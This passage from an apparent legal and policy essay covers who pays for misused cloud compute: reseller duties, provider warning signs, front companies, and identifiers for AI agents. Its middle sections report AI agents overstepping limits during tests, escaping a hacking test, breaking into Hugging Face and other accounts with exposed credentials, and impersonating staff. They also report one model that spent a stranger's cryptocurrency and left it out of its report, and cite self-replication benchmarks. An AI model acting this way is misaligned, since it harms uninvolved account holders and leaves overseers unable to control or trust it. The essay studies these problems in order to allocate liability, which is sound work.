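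The reseller would fail almost any test of reasonable care, because it could easily have asked for the customer's name. The software company might pass or fail, depending on whether it had set a spending limit and restricted what the agent could access.

### Duties on resellers

The reseller is the only party that deals with the laboratory directly, so it can identify the customer more easily than the operator can. The 2024 identification proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' identities but not to pass the names on. A stronger rule would require each reseller to give the provider identifying records, at least for customers using more than a certain number of chips, and hold the reseller liable for missing or false records.

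Banks do something similar. Under the US "travel rule", a bank that sends a transfer of $3,000 or more must pass the sender's name and address to the next bank, which passes them on. The rule works partly because every bank in the chain already has duties of its own. The compute version would have to cover anyone who sublets chips, whether or not they call themselves a reseller.

Resellers will object that the provider could use the list to take their customers. This concern is reasonable, since large providers sell to the same companies. An independent office could hold the names instead until a regulator needed them. A size threshold would also exempt a company that lends eight chips to a university. Neither change would help if the reseller's customer was itself a well-prepared front for someone else.

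A duty on resellers should also specify who gives refunds. The post *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* describes a disputed bill of about $10,300 that Google's reseller Searce issued for a public transport app. If the customer owes Searce and Searce owes Google, a refund from Google does not automatically reach the customer. The law could require the reseller to pass it on.

### Providers that ignore warning signs

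Once a theft has begun, the provider can usually stop it most easily, because it sees the use before the customer sees the bill. Its billing system may even make the theft worse. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a customer describes a bill of about $14,000 that built up at a family tyre shop in Brazil on 10 June. Google's system charged the account 2,000 reais, about $400, at 12:22. Four minutes later, the customer says, it began raising the amount that the shop could owe before the next charge. Google had good reason to telephone a tyre shop with no history of heavy use before raising that amount, although such increases may suit a growing business.

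Under Regulation E, a bank can count as notified, even without a report from the customer, when it "becomes aware of circumstances leading to the reasonable belief" that somebody has made or may make an unauthorised transfer. A cloud law could copy this rule and make the provider bear losses from that moment. The hospital would then owe nothing for jobs that ran after the provider's own alarm went off. The operator in Malaysia would share the reseller's liability if it had seen the reseller advertising the same chips to other companies.

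A provider that is liable only for warnings it noticed may choose to look for fewer. The export-control "knowledge" standard is meant to prevent this by counting deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that a company left out an alarm on purpose. A short list of compulsory alarms would be easier to enforce.

Liability could also make providers too quick to close accounts, as some banks are. A thief who resells access fills the victim's account with requests from strangers, so the provider may suspect the victim of running a relay. A temporary limit on the account would do less damage than a ban.

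### Criminal liability for fronting

A fine has little effect on a company that somebody set up for one project and can abandon. Criminal liability applies to the people behind the company, including a director who signs documents for a fee. They can prevent the harm just by telling the truth.

Existing criminal law covers some of this conduct. Opening accounts with forged passports, for example, may be identity fraud. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritize identity-fraud, computer-intrusion and wire-fraud cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order specifically mentions the use of AI agents.

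A front company with genuine papers that pays its rent in full is a harder case. Wire fraud may still apply, because the US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss. But if the operator never asks who the company is renting for, the director may not have lied. Adding that question to the contract would take almost no effort and would make a later prosecution much easier.

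The reseller could face criminal charges if it knew about the laboratory and hid it, though probably not for carelessness alone. The hospital and the software company did not pretend to be anyone else. Prosecutors would also have to choose their targets sensibly, since the recruiter knows what the account is for, but a villager paid $30 to show a passport to a camera may not.

### AI agents as users of accounts

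The software company's agent used a genuine account, and the provider knows whose it is. But the company may not have intended or noticed what the agent did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can obtain compute by themselves. Its RepliBench tests measure skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a KYC check for a financial service and buying compute from a cloud provider. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access. AISI warns that the tests are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. The models are now more than a year old, and agents have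 since got into real accounts.

In the most serious disclosure, in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced its models' usual refusals for a test of hacking ability, and that the models had escaped from the test and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Along the way, they used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They routed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read the other two.

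Another company's cloud account also became a base for the attack. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open an interface that let anyone run code. Modal told Axios that the flaw was in the customer's code and that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). An investigator who relied on Modal's account records would have identified that customer, which was in much the same position as the hospital.

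Smaller incidents followed. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that OpenAI models meant to look up public data broke into the systems holding it. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. In October, agents in an outside evaluator's test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data (Epoch AI, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, 2026). Several of these incidents happened during safety or hacking tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agent would do the same.

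### Who answers for an agent?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a website could shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their credentials, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts.

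The same court took a different view of an AI agent in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Assistant can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court lifted a preliminary ban on the Assistant because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant worked through the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon directly. The court did not rule out a different result for more autonomous agents, or claims under contract or tort law.

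Perplexity's users had asked the Assistant to shop, but nobody in the software company's case asked the agent to use a stranger's credentials, so it is hard to say anyone accessed the account intentionally. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this problem of an agent committing a crime to achieve a lawful goal. A court might find nobody guilty, which seems fair if the company took care, but the stranger would still be left with a bill.

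Civil law is more useful here. Agency law binds people to what their representatives do within their actual or apparent authority, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If courts treat software the same way, the company will have to pay for the 500 chips because the provider received what looked like a normal order.

The stranger's claim is harder to decide. In a 1978 Indian case, the court held that an employee's fraud fell outside the course of employment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a court applying that case to an AI agent would ask whether the act was within the agent's "configured scope". Under this test, a company could escape liability by writing narrow instructions while giving its agent wide permissions. Strict liability to outsiders would be better, because the company can prevent the harm most cheaply by limiting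 the agent's spending and internet access. If victims had to prove negligence, they would have to reconstruct from the outside how the company had set up its software.

The model's developer should share the cost if the model tends to take credentials however carefully customers instruct it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including defects that arise from learning after release. But it compensates only individuals, so it would not cover a business's cloud bill. The AI Act does not fill the gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that companies using high-risk AI systems have no duty under the Act to anticipate that an agent might be hijacked or act beyond its intended use.

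Some organisations that ran the agents have voluntarily accepted some responsibility. OpenAI said it was notifying the services its models had entered. SecurityBrief UK reports that after an agent in one of AISI's tests caused trouble on the software site GitHub, the institute helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users. Both organisations had reputations to protect and could find out which agent was responsible.

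A model that copied itself onto the hospital's account and kept running there would have no responsible holder. The hospital did not start it, and whoever did may have lost control of it or be impossible to find. The threat of liability could still encourage developers to keep models from escaping and providers to shut down intruders quickly, though it cannot deter a program that owns nothing. If nobody could trace the developer, only insurance or a common fund could pay the victims.

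### Identifiers for agents

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was involved until OpenAI came forward (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Several researchers want agents to carry identifiers that would provide such information.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that such an identifier could connect an agent's activity on different services and link the agent to any sub-agents it creates, which an ordinary login token cannot do. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an organisation must register each sub-agent from the moment it is created, or investigators cannot follow the chain back to a person.

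*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling one agent from another over time, even when each consists of many copies and several models. The paper proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity owned by a human, through which AI systems could own property, make contracts and go to court. Thin identity is enough to decide who pays the stranger's bill. Thick identity matters more if the law tries to influence the agents directly.

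*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and suggests holding agents themselves responsible where tracing a person is impractical. It notes that several people may own different parts of an agent without any of them directly determining its behaviour. But a penalty on software compensates nobody unless the software has assets. The Algorithmic Corporation has an advantage here if the law requires it to hold enough money.

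Identifiers would work best for agents that rent compute openly. A provider could refuse to start hundreds of chips for an agent unless its identifier was linked to a registered company with a spending limit. The software company's agent might then have failed to rent its 500 chips. But an intruder has no reason to show an identifier, and an agent using stolen credentials would appear under the victim's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that thieves could steal identifiers too.

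Linking everything an agent does would also reveal a lot about its user, so the developer or operator should probably keep the full record and release it only after an incident. If the registered owner is an Algorithmic Corporation, a regulator has to find out who controls it, as with any other company.
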